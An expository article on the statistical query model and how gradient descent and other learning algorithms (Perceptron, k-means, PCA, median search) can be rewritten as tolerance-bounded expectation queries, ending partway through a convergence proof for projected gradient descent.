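# The statistical query model and gradient-based optimisation: learning algorithms as sequences of expectation queries

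## Learning from averages instead of individual examples

The statistical query model is a mathematical model of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from approximate averages instead of individual training examples. The algorithm submits functions that each take one example as input, and receives each function's approximate average over the distribution the data come from. Michael Kearns introduced the model in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* (1993) as a general way to build learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels in their training data.

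Many familiar algorithms need only averages. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, list k-means clustering, principal component analysis, simulated annealing and neural networks among the methods that can run on such queries. The only algorithm they knew of at the time that provably cannot was Gaussian elimination for linear equations over a finite field, which recovers parity functions (functions that indicate whether the number of ones among a hidden set of input bits is odd). Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can use these queries because its gradient is an average over examples. Theorists therefore use the model both to design algorithms and to prove that whole families of algorithms, including gradient methods, must fail on certain problems.

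### The data distribution, the sample and the loss

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. An example z = (x, y) consists of a patient's record x and a label y, which is 1 if the patient returned and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that the hospital's n past cases, called the sample S, are independent draws from an unknown probability distribution D over such pairs, called the data distribution. A good predictor has to do well on D, which also covers patients the hospital has not yet seen.

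A loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number that measures how badly a predictor with parameters θ does on the example z. For a predicted probability of return, a common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Training means looking for parameters that make the average loss small.

"On average" has two meanings here. The population average of a function φ is its expectation over the data distribution, E[φ(z)] with z drawn from D. The empirical average is its mean over the sample, (1/n) Σ φ(zᵢ). For example, φ could be 1 for patients who are over 60 and return, and 0 for everyone else. If such patients make up 12 per cent of D, the population average is 0.12, while a sample of 1,000 cases might give 0.127. The hospital wants to know the population average but can compute only the empirical one.

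### Learning from random examples, and the trouble with wrong labels

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set up the framework that Kearns later restricted. The learner calls a routine that returns random examples of an unknown concept. In the original version these are positive examples only, and a second routine may classify inputs that the learner picks. The examples come from a fixed distribution about which the learner may assume nothing. The learner must produce, within a polynomial number of steps, a rule that with high probability is wrong on only a small fraction of cases.

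The version in common use today has labelled examples, and Kearns (1998) defines it for a class of possible target functions. For every target f in the class, every data distribution, every target error ε and every failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule h that disagrees with f with probability at most ε. It must do so in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length of the inputs and the size of f. The definition allows a failure probability because any finite sample may, by chance, be unrepresentative. Later authors call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

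A learner in this framework may use an example in any way, and some ways are fragile. Suppose the patients who return are exactly those who are over 60, diabetic and living alone. A simple algorithm for learning this rule starts with a long list of candidate conditions and removes every condition that some returning patient fails to meet. If the labels are correct, it never removes a condition that belongs to the rule. But if even one non-diabetic patient is wrongly labelled as returning, the algorithm permanently removes "diabetic".

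Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had formalised this kind of error in 1988. In their model, each label flips independently with some probability ν below one half, called the noise rate. They also gave an algorithm for rules of the "and" type that tolerates noise rates close to one half. Kearns recounts that a few isolated successes followed, but nobody had a general way to turn an algorithm for clean labels into one for noisy labels. He looked for a condition on the learner that would guarantee such a conversion, and found that the learner should use averages and ignore what he called "the idiosyncrasies of a particular sample".

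Averages help because one flipped label barely changes them: in a sample of 1,000, it moves the average of a function with values in [−1, 1] by at most 0.002. Thousands of random flips in a larger sample move the average further, but the shift depends on the noise rate ν, and the learner can correct for it. Kearns proved that any class that can be learned efficiently from averages can also be learned efficiently when labels are flipped at random, at any noise rate below one half.

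### The query and its tolerance

In the 1993 model, a query is a function that maps a labelled example to 0 or 1, together with an "allowed approximation error". The learner submits both and receives an estimate of the probability that the function equals 1. In the slightly more general modern form, a statistical query is a function φ of one example with values in [−1, 1], and its tolerance τ is the largest error allowed in the answer. Feldman uses this wording in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) and credits Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur with the observation that real-valued queries add no significant power.

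The respondent is an imagined device, the STAT oracle. Given φ, STAT(τ) returns some number v with

|v − E[φ(z)]| ≤ τ.

The query about returning patients over 60 has a true average of 0.12, so an oracle with τ = 0.05 may return any value v from 0.07 to 0.17. The definition places no other restriction on v, so the error need not be random. A learner that repeats the query a hundred times and averages the replies may gain nothing, because the oracle may return 0.17 every time.

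This pessimism is useful because an algorithm that works with every permitted answer works with any source of answers that meets the tolerance. The source might be a sample average, data with flipped labels, or a system that adds noise to protect privacy, each with its own pattern of errors. The definition of success also becomes simpler. STAT always stays within its tolerance, so the learner no longer needs an allowance for an unlucky sample, and Kearns drops δ from the definition.

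The same convention matters for impossibility proofs, because the oracle may return 0 whenever the true average is within τ of zero, and the learner then gains almost no information.

The model has to limit how small τ can be, because an extremely precise average can carry information that no realistic sample reveals. Kearns therefore requires an efficient learner to keep 1/τ below some polynomial in 1/ε, the input length and the size of the target. He also requires that each query can be evaluated in polynomial time, since otherwise the learner could hide an intractable computation inside φ. Together, these restrictions ensure that anyone with ordinary random examples can simulate the oracle efficiently.

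### What one answer costs

The natural stand-in for the oracle is the empirical average. How many examples does it need? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the answer. For n independent values φ(z₁), …, φ(zₙ) between −1 and 1,

Pr[ |(1/n) Σ φ(zᵢ) − E[φ(z)]| > τ ] ≤ 2 exp(−nτ²/2).

The average meets the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ if the right-hand side is at most δ. Taking logarithms turns this into nτ²/2 ≥ ln(2/δ), or

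n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/τ².

With δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 7.38, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 740 examples and a tolerance of 0.01 about 73,800. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies the sample size by a hundred. Increasing confidence has a much smaller effect. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at τ = 0.1 only raises the requirement from about 740 to about 1,520. The dimension of the data does not appear in the formula because a query reduces each example to a single number before averaging.

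The polynomial limit on τ excludes tolerances that would require an infeasible number of examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts a tolerance of 10⁻³ with one of 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of input bits. By Hoeffding's bound, a tolerance of 10⁻³ requires about 7.4 million examples, a large but feasible number. For d = 50, a tolerance of 2⁻ᵈ requires about 9 × 10³⁰ examples.

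The query complexity of a query algorithm is the number of queries it asks, and its estimation complexity is the number of examples that suffices to answer any one of them. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala, 2015) sets the estimation complexity at 1/τ² for STAT(τ), leaving out the constant and the confidence term. This is not the sample size for the whole algorithm, because Hoeffding's bound covers one query that the learner chose before seeing any data. Answering many queries from the same sample takes more examples, especially if later queries depend on earlier answers.

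### An oracle that errs like a sample

STAT has the same tolerance for every query, whereas a real sample average is more accurate for some functions than for others. If an event almost never happens, nearly every sample will show it as rare, and the estimate will be off by very little. Feldman and colleagues, in their work on planted cliques, defined a second oracle to reflect this. For a query with values in [0, 1] and expectation p, VSTAT(n) returns a number v with

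|v − p| ≤ max{ 1/n, √(p(1 − p)/n) }.

When φ takes only the values 0 and 1, p(1 − p)/n is exactly the variance of the average of n examples, so its square root is the typical size of the sampling error. With n = 10,000, the allowed error is 0.005 for p = 0.5 and about 0.001 for p = 0.01. For p = 0.000001, it is the floor of 1/n, which is 0.0001. STAT with the matching tolerance of 1/√n would allow an error of 0.01 in all three cases. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, notes that VSTAT can also estimate the mean of a real-valued function to within about σ/√n, where σ is the function's standard deviation, up to logarithmic factors.

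The difference is largest for rare events. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and the hospital wants to estimate the share of all patients who have the disease and return. It wants the estimate to be within a tenth of the disease's frequency, which is an error of 0.001. The estimation complexity is 1/0.001², or a million, under STAT and 10,000 under VSTAT. The VSTAT figure is the sensible one, since 10,000 patients include about 100 with the disease.

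For many purposes a loss of this size is harmless, because a million is still polynomial in 10,000. But it matters in the problem Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues studied, which is to detect a hidden, fully connected group of vertices in a random bipartite graph. This task becomes easy at only about the square of the sample size at which researchers believe it is intractable, so an oracle that misstates the sample size by a square makes the two cases hard to tell apart. Feldman and colleagues also addressed the concern that worst-case errors make problems look artificially hard. They considered a milder oracle that draws a fresh example for each query and returns the true value of a yes-or-no function on it. They showed that VSTAT(n), with n proportional to t, can simulate t of this oracle's answers, so their lower bounds also apply to the milder oracle.

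### Why a gradient is a query

A decomposable loss is a loss over a sample that is the average of one term per example:

F_S(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

*Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives losses whose terms each depend on a single example as the standard case in which each coordinate of the gradient is a statistical query. Squared error and the usual classification losses have this form, but a ranking loss that compares pairs of examples does not, because each of its terms depends on two examples.

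The population counterpart of F_S is the expected loss F(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)]. Its gradient, the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the parameters, takes two lines. For a distribution that gives probability D(z) to each example z,

∇F(θ) = ∇ Σ D(z) ℓ(θ, z)
= Σ D(z) ∇ℓ(θ, z) = E[∇ℓ(θ, z)].

The second line holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives and D(z) does not depend on θ. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum, and moving the derivative inside it requires mild regularity conditions. The expected gradient is called the population gradient, and the average of ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) over the sample is called the empirical gradient.

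A query must have values in [−1, 1], but a derivative can be any size. Rescaling solves this if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that its per-example gradient has norm at most some constant L for every example and every θ in the permitted range. Each coordinate of ∇ℓ(θ, z) then lies between −L and L. Dividing a coordinate by L gives a valid query, and multiplying the answer by L gives the same coordinate of the population gradient with an error of at most Lτ.

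For example, suppose a predictor has one parameter θ and loss ½(θx − y)², with θ, x and y all between −1 and 1. The derivative for one example is (θx − y)x, which lies between −2 and 2, so we can take L = 2. The learner submits φ(x, y) = (θx − y)x/2, with its current value of θ filled in, and doubles the answer. With τ = 0.01, this gives the slope of the expected loss to within 0.02 without the learner receiving any individual pair (x, y).

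With d parameters, this simple scheme takes d queries per step, so T steps take dT queries. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) uses the same count, with a tolerance of about 1/√n for each query, which is the error of a sample average for a single query if we again leave out the confidence term.

### Full-batch and stochastic gradient descent

Gradient descent (GD) in its full-batch form averages the gradient over the whole sample and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

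θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇F_S(θₜ),

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full average with an average over a small random batch of b examples, or over just one. Each step then costs b gradient evaluations instead of n, which is why practitioners prefer it for large data sets. The batch gradient is right on average but much noisier. For parameters chosen without reference to the data, Hoeffding's bound at 95 per cent confidence puts a rescaled gradient coordinate within 0.012 of its population value for n = 50,000. For a batch of 32 it guarantees only 0.48, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

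GD therefore resembles a query algorithm more closely than SGD does. Theorists usually model SGD with a different oracle, which returns a random vector whose expectation is the true gradient. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala note that the analysis of such methods differs from their own, although the two approaches need comparable numbers of examples in most of the settings they consider. A more serious difference is that, with a batch of one, each SGD update depends on a single example and its label, whereas STAT never gives a learner access to individual examples. For this reason, Zhao warns that query lower bounds apply most directly to gradient descent on noisy population gradients, and that extending them to an actual training procedure requires a separate argument that queries can reproduce its updates.

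## Rewriting an algorithm as a sequence of expectation queries

Gradient descent is easy to express in queries because its only contact with the data is an average. Other algorithms search for a misclassified example, assign points to clusters or sort values, and a query version of them has to do the same work with averages. The rewriting usually takes five steps:

1. Find each place where the algorithm reads the data.
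2. Write what it reads there as the average of a function of one example, with the algorithm's current parameters filled in as constants.
3. Scale or clip that function so that its values lie in [−1, 1].
4. Replace exact tests, such as "is this zero?" or "which is largest?", with tests that still work when every answer is off by τ.
5. Work out how small τ has to be for the algorithm to succeed, and check that 1/τ stays polynomial.

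Writing down the averages is mostly routine. Difficulties tend to come from the exact tests and the tolerance, because an algorithm designed for exact data may rely on differences too small to detect in any sample of realistic size.

### A gradient step for logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a probability. If a patient's record is a vector x with d entries, the predicted probability of return is g(θ·x), where g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. For a patient who returned, this is −log g(θ·x), and because g′ = g(1 − g), its derivative with respect to θⱼ is −(1 − g(θ·x))xⱼ. For a patient who did not return, the derivative is g(θ·x)xⱼ. One formula covers both cases:

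∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = (g(θ·x) − y) xⱼ.

The learner submits φⱼ(x, y) = (g(θ·x) − y)xⱼ for each of the d coordinates, receives answers vⱼ, and replaces each θⱼ with θⱼ − ηvⱼ. If the entries of x lie between −1 and 1, the values of φⱼ do too, and the queries need no scaling.

Suppose x₁ is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else. Let 30 per cent of patients be over 60, and let 12 per cent of all patients be over 60 and return. At θ = 0 the model predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the true average of φ₁ is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.03. This is positive, so the weight should fall, as expected when only 40 per cent of the over-60s return. With τ = 0.05 the oracle may return −0.02 and send the weight in the wrong direction, whereas τ = 0.01 guarantees the right sign. Errors also accumulate across coordinates. Sorrell (2025) calculates in the lecture notes *Statistical Queries Cont* that d coordinates, each with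 an error of up to Lτ, give a gradient vector with an error of up to √d·Lτ.

The step changes θ, so the next d queries are different functions. The learner cannot write down its second round of queries until it has the answers to the first, which is why *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) uses gradient descent as an example of an adaptive algorithm.

### The Perceptron

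The Perceptron looks for a weight vector w that separates two classes, meaning that y(w·x) is positive for every example x with label y = 1 or y = −1. It starts with w = 0, finds an example that w misclassifies, adds yx to w, and repeats until none is left. An oracle that returns only averages cannot return an individual misclassified example.

The query version adds the average of all misclassified examples instead. It uses d + 1 queries per update:

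φ₀(x, y) = 1 if y(w·x) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise;
φⱼ(x, y) = yxⱼ if y(w·x) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The answer to φ₀ estimates the share of examples that w misclassifies. Dividing the answer to φⱼ by this share gives an estimate of the j-th entry of the average of yx over those examples.

To see why this still works, suppose every x has length at most 1 and some unit vector w* separates the classes with margin γ, meaning that y(w*·x) ≥ γ for every example. Each ordinary update raises w*·w by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most 1, because

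‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖²

and the middle term is not positive for a misclassified example. After M updates, w*·w is at least γM, while ‖w‖ is at most √M. Since w*·w cannot exceed ‖w‖, M is at most 1/γ². The argument uses only three facts about the added vector: its length is at most 1, its product with w* is at least γ, and its product with w is not positive. An average of vectors with these properties has them too, so the bound still holds.

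The answers are approximate, but Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala show that an estimate within γ/3 of the true average vector is good enough. Each update then makes progress of at least 2γ/3 along w*, and the bound on the number of updates rises from 1/γ² to 9/(4γ²). Although the learner does not know w*, it knows w, so it can enforce the other two properties by moving its estimate to the nearest vector that has them.

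### One step of k-means

The k-means algorithm groups points around a fixed number of centres. Each step assigns every point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. The assignment produces a result for every point, but the algorithm does not need to output these results. It takes in a list of centres and returns a new list, so the assignment can be done inside the query. *Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005) makes this observation for a database that protects the people in it by releasing only noisy sums, and so cannot release a result for each point.

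For a current centre cᵢ, the queries are

φᵢ(x) = 1 if cᵢ is the centre nearest to x, and 0 otherwise;
φᵢⱼ(x) = xⱼ if cᵢ is the centre nearest to x, and 0 otherwise.

The j-th coordinate of the new centre is the answer to φᵢⱼ divided by the answer to φᵢ. Each centre requires d + 1 queries per step.

### Conditional probabilities and small denominators

The Perceptron and k-means both divide one answer by another. Kearns noted that a learner can estimate any conditional probability this way, since Pr[A | B] = Pr[A and B]/Pr[B]. But the error in the ratio can be much larger than τ. Let p be the true denominator and a the true numerator, with |a| ≤ p, and let the answers be p + e₀ and a + e₁. Then

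(a + e₁)/(p + e₀) − a/p = (e₁ − (a/p)e₀)/(p + e₀),

which is at most 2τ/(p − τ) in size if p is larger than τ.

With τ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.04 for a cluster that holds half of the data and 0.22 for one that holds a tenth. For a cluster with 2 per cent of the data it is 2, which is useless if the coordinates run from 0 to 1. Reducing the error for this cluster to about 0.05 requires τ = 0.0005, which means an estimation complexity of 4 million under STAT or about 78,000 under VSTAT.

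Whether a small denominator matters depends on the algorithm. In the Perceptron, the denominator is the share of misclassified examples. The learner can stop once this share falls below the target error ε, so it never has to divide by anything much smaller than ε. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala obtain an estimation complexity of about 1/(εγ)² with STAT and 1/(εγ²) with VSTAT. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, these are 1,000,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Both results use their more efficient method of estimating a vector; estimating it coordinate by coordinate adds another factor of d.

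A k-means program needs a rule for small clusters, such as leaving the centre where it was. Blum and colleagues also faced this problem in ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data on the most informative attribute. Their version stops splitting when a branch holds too few records for the noisy counts to be useful. It also accepts any attribute whose information gain is within a fixed margin of the best, because noisy answers cannot show which of two nearly equal attributes is better. Kearns did not consider the difficulty of conditioning on rare events a serious restriction of the model, since a learner with ordinary random examples could not estimate such a conditional probability either.

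### Power iteration for principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. If the data have mean zero, the first direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix A = E[xxᵀ], whose (i, j) entry is the average of xᵢxⱼ. If the mean is not zero, the learner estimates it with d queries and subtracts it. Power iteration starts from a random vector w and repeatedly multiplies it by A, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication stretches the part of w along the top eigenvector more than the rest.

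Blum and colleagues query every entry of A and compute the eigenvectors from the answers. By symmetry this takes d(d + 1)/2 queries, all of which the learner can write down in advance. The alternative is to query only the product that the next multiplication needs. The i-th entry of Aw is the average of

φᵢ(x) = xᵢ(x·w),

which lies in [−1, 1] if x has length at most 1. For d = 1,000, this costs 1,000 queries per multiplication, compared with 500,500 for the whole matrix.

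*The Noisy Power Method* (Hardt and Price, 2013) analyses the power method when an error vector G is added after each multiplication. An adversary may choose G based on earlier steps, which suits an oracle like STAT. The method gets within ε of the top eigenvector after a number of steps that grows like σ₁/(σ₁ − σ₂) times a logarithm, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues. This holds if G has length at most ε(σ₁ − σ₂)/5 and its component along the top eigenvector is at most of order (σ₁ − σ₂)/√d, where d is the dimension. The limit on the component matters at the start, because a random starting vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the top eigenvector, and a larger error could wipe it out.

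If each of the d answers is within τ, the length of G is at most √d·τ, so the first condition holds if τ ≤ ε(σ₁ − σ₂)/(5√d). With d = 100, a gap of 0.1 between the eigenvalues and ε = 0.1, this gives τ = 0.0002 and an estimation complexity of 25 million. The estimation complexity is polynomial but large, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. A faster algorithm may tolerate less error. *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) describes an accelerated version from 2023 that needs fewer multiplications, but whose original analysis allowed only errors of about ε raised to a very large power.

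### A median by binary search

A learner can find a median from averages, even though the median is not itself an average. For any threshold a, the probability that a value is at least a is the average of a function that is 1 when the value is at least a and 0 otherwise. The learner can then use binary search to find the threshold where this probability crosses one half.

Suppose the hospital wants the median length of stay, in whole days from 0 to 63. The first query is φ(z) = 1 if the stay is at least 32 days, and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 0.08, far fewer than half of patients stay that long, so the learner tries 16, then 8, then 4, while the answers remain below one half. If the answer at 4 is 0.60, the median is at least 4, so the learner tries 6. If the answer at 6 is 0.47, it tries 5, and if the answer there is 0.52, the search ends at 5 days after six queries.

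An exact search would test whether the true probability is at least 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the search can go in the wrong direction only where the true probability is within 0.05 of 0.5, so it returns a value between the 45th and 55th percentiles. This limits the error in rank but not in days, because those percentiles could be far apart if hardly anyone stays between 5 and 20 days.

*Dealing with Range Anxiety in Mean Estimation via Statistical Queries* (Feldman, 2016) gives the general version. To find the value that a share p of examples reach or exceed, with a slack of β in that share, the search takes log₂|Z| queries to VSTAT(4p/β²), where |Z| is the number of possible values. Finding the median with a slack of 0.1 therefore requires VSTAT(200). The method is also practical for extreme percentiles. Finding the cutoff for the top 1 per cent with a slack of half a percentage point requires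 VSTAT(1,600), whereas STAT would need a tolerance of 0.0025 and hence an estimation complexity of 160,000.

### Functions with a large range

The scaling step does little harm when a function stays within a few units of zero, but it can make the answer useless when the function has rare large values. Suppose hospital bills average €5,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and the largest possible bill is €1 million. The average of 10,000 random bills has a typical error of €100. To make a valid query, the learner divides each bill by a million and multiplies the answer by a million. STAT with τ = 0.01 then allows an error of €10,000, which is twice the average bill. VSTAT(10,000) still allows an error of about €705.

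The query model limits the range of a function, while the error of a sample average depends on the function's variance. A learner can clip the function to reduce its range, but choosing where to clip requires information about the distribution, which Feldman's algorithm gets through queries. The algorithm first searches for an approximate median and subtracts it, which leaves values whose mean square is at most four times the variance. It then treats positive and negative values separately, searching for a cutoff that only about 8/n to 16/n of the examples reach or exceed, and clips there. Finally, it divides the remaining range into bands, each reaching twice as high as the one below, and queries each band separately. Large values are rare, and VSTAT is accurate for rare events, so the high bands contribute little error even after the learner scales their answers back up.

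The total error is at most 8σ log₂(8n)/√n + ζ, where σ is the standard deviation and ζ is a rounding error that the learner chooses. The number of queries grows only with the logarithms of n, 1/ζ and a rough upper bound on the size of the values, so a learner can replace one bounded-variance query with a modest number of bounded-range queries. For the hospital's bills, the constant and the logarithm bring the error bound to about €13,000, which is worse than simple scaling under VSTAT. The method helps when the range is vastly larger than the standard deviation or has no limit. Feldman uses it to extend query versions of gradient descent to losses whose per-example gradients have bounded variance but no fixed maximum.

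### Haussler's conjunction learner

Some algorithms cannot be translated directly. For example, the elimination method for "and" rules permanently drops "diabetic" from the rule after a single wrongly labelled patient. David Haussler published a refinement of this method in 1988 for the case where only s of the d candidate conditions matter and s is much smaller than d. His algorithm first eliminates every condition that some returning patient fails. It then picks a few of the remaining conditions to exclude the patients who did not return, each time choosing the condition that excludes the most patients not yet excluded. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of d.

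Let xᵢ be 1 if a patient meets condition i. The test "some returning patient fails condition i" becomes

Pr[xᵢ = 0 and y = 1] > 0.

The probability on the left is the average of a valid query function, but a query cannot establish that it is exactly zero, because probabilities of zero and τ/2 can produce the same answer when answers are only accurate to within τ. A particular combination of 50 yes-or-no conditions may have a probability as low as 2⁻⁵⁰, so eliminating a condition because of one counterexample would require a tolerance far smaller than the model allows.

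Kearns fixed the algorithm by keeping condition i whenever the estimate of Pr[xᵢ = 0 | y = 1] is below a threshold of order ε/r, where r is the largest number of conditions the final rule may contain. A condition in the true rule never fails for a returning patient, so its estimate is close to zero and the condition is kept. Some irrelevant conditions are kept too, but each wrongly excludes only a share of order ε/r of the returning patients, so even r of them together exclude only a share of order ε.

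The conditional probability is a ratio with denominator Pr[y = 1]. If Pr[y = 1] is below ε, the learner can predict that nobody returns, with error below ε. Otherwise, dividing by Pr[y = 1] magnifies errors by at most about 1/ε, so the numerator needs a tolerance of order ε²/r.

The selection stage needs less precision. The learner considers the non-returning patients who meet all the conditions picked so far, and estimates what share of them each surviving condition would exclude. The s true conditions together exclude all of these patients, so at least one excludes 1/s of them or more, and an accuracy of order 1/s is enough to find a good pick. If each pick excludes 1/s of the patients who remain, then (1 − 1/s)ʳ of the non-returning patients are left after r picks. For s = 3 and ε = 0.1, six picks suffice, since (2/3)⁶ is about 0.09. The elimination stage then needs a tolerance of about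 0.01/6, or 0.0017, and an estimation complexity of about 360,000, ignoring constants.

Kearns's repaired version tolerates wrong labels, but it needs more examples than Haussler's. Its sample size grows with s³ rather than s, and with 1/ε⁴, although it still grows only with the logarithm of d.

### Why so many algorithms can be rewritten

Most losses minimised in machine learning are decomposable, so their gradients are averages. Many methods that do not follow a gradient still update their parameters from counts, means and products of two coordinates, all of which are averages of simple functions. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues point out that algorithms often compute an empirical average because it is close to the expectation. The query version of such an algorithm replaces the empirical average with a direct query for that expectation.

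The practical value of this structure became clear in parallel computing. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, wrote ten standard methods in what they called summation form. The computer splits the data among its processors, each processor sums a function over its own share, and a final step adds the partial sums. Their ten methods include logistic regression, k-means and principal component analysis. Some of the others, along with a second way to fit logistic regression, look like this:

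| Method | Functions to average | What the algorithm does with the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | xᵢxⱼ and xᵢy | Solves a linear system for θ |
| Naive Bayes | Indicators of each label, alone and with each feature value | Divides to get conditional probabilities |
| Newton's method for logistic regression | The gradient, and g(θ·x)(1 − g(θ·x))xᵢxⱼ | Multiplies the gradient by an inverse matrix of second derivatives |
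| Expectation-maximisation for a mixture of Gaussians | Each component's weight for x, and that weight times x and times products of its centred coordinates | Divides to get shares, means and covariances |
| Neural network | The derivative of the loss with respect to each connection weight | Takes a gradient step |

Chu and colleagues tested the ten methods on data sets of about 30,000 to 2.5 million examples. With two processors, the average speed-up ranged from 1.82 for support vector machines to 2.08 for Gaussian discriminant analysis. On a simulated 64-core chip, a neural network ran 54 times as fast as on one core and logistic regression 53 times as fast.

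These results confirm that the methods use their data through sums, but not that they tolerate errors in those sums. Summation form computes the sums exactly, so the experiments never tested an algorithm with answers that were off by τ. In linear regression, if two features are nearly copies of each other, the matrix of averages xᵢxⱼ may have an eigenvalue as small as 0.001. An error of 0.001 in its entries can then leave the linear system without a unique solution. The query version therefore needs a smaller tolerance or some regularisation, while the parallel version needs no change because its averages are exact.

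Researchers still use the procedure to show that new algorithms fit the model. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), which studies learning when the class may contain no rule that fits the labels perfectly, shows in an appendix that its main results also hold for query algorithms. This requires, among other steps, turning queries about pairs (x, z) into queries about the original examples (x, y). The new query functions still take values in [−1, 1], so the tolerance does not change.

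### Gaussian elimination and the lookup of single examples

Gaussian elimination fails at the step of writing each operation as an average. Suppose a label is the parity of a hidden subset of three bits, and let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset. The examples 110, 011 and 111, with labels 1, 1 and 0, give three equations modulo 2:

c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1, so c₂ = 0 and c₁ = 1, and the hidden subset consists of bits 1 and 3. Each operation combines two particular examples, and the result depends on every label being correct. If the first label flips to 0, the same calculation returns bits 1 and 2.

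When the inputs are uniformly random, each single bit is uncorrelated with the label, so a query about any one bit and the label reveals nothing about the subset of bits that determines the parity. This alone does not rule out a cleverer rewriting. The Perceptron also did not seem to fit the model at first, as Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues recall. For parities, however, Kearns proved that no efficient query algorithm exists.

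Gaussian elimination is no longer the only known example of an algorithm that cannot be rewritten as a sequence of expectation queries. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, adds hashing and bucketing methods. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) adds lattice basis reduction, which finds short vectors among the integer combinations of given vectors. The paper proves a lower bound on query algorithms for finding a hidden sparse vector, and a known lattice algorithm beats that bound.

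*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) compares lattice reduction with Gaussian elimination and finds that both exploit exact algebraic structure and fail under a small amount of noise. Feldman likewise considers Gaussian elimination too brittle for more realistic statistical problems. Both methods are genuine exceptions, but they matter mainly for data with an exact hidden structure and almost no errors.

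The learner cannot look up a single example, because a query that equals 1 only for one exact record has an average close to zero when the population is large, and the oracle may return 0 whether or not that record exists. A nearest-neighbour predictor needs such a lookup, since it copies the label of the stored patient most similar to a new one. The learner can instead estimate the share of patients who return among all those similar to the new one, which is a ratio of two averages, as long as the group of similar patients is not too small.

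## Running gradient descent on a convex Lipschitz loss through queries

When gradient descent runs on queries, STAT may return a slightly wrong answer for every coordinate of the gradient at every step. If the loss is convex and Lipschitz, hundreds of these small errors do not add up to a useless result, and we can calculate how much error the method can tolerate.

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. The graph of a differentiable convex function never lies below any of its tangent planes. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and its per-example gradient, (g(θ·x) − y)x, is never longer than x. The loss is therefore Lipschitz with L = 1 if the hospital scales every record to length at most 1.

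### A bound on the excess loss

The learner keeps θ inside a convex set K whose points all lie within distance R of the starting point θ₁. Let θ* be the point of K with the lowest expected loss F. At step t, the learner obtains an estimate gₜ of the gradient ∇F(θₜ) with an error of at most β in Euclidean norm, and moves to

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − ηgₜ),

where Π replaces a point outside K with the nearest point in K. This is projected gradient descent. If an estimate is longer than L, the learner first shortens it to length L. This cannot increase the error, because the true gradient is never longer than L.

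After T steps, the learner outputs θ̄, the average of θ₁ and the later points at which it asked for a gradient. The excess loss of θ̄, meaning the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the minimum, satisfies

F(θ̄) − F(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + 2Rβ.

The first term depends on the distance to the minimiser, the second on the step size and the third on the gradient error. Livni (2022), in *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, gives the same bound up to constants and calls it an easy adaptation of the classical analysis. The proof tracks the squared distance from θₜ to θ*.

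**Step 1: one update.** Moving a point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any member of that set. Hence

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − ηgₜ − θ*‖²
= ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Since gₜ has length at most L, rearranging gives

gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) ≤ (‖θₜ − θ*‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖²)/(2η) + ηL²/2.

**Step 2: from distance to loss.** The tangent plane at θₜ lies on or below the graph of F, also at θ*. This means that

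F(θₜ) − F(θ*) ≤ ∇F(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ*)
= gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + (∇F(θₜ) − gₜ)·(θₜ − θ*).

Step 1 bounds the first product. The second product is at most the length of the gradient error (at most β) times the distance from θₜ to θ* (at most 2R), so the error adds at most 2Rβ.

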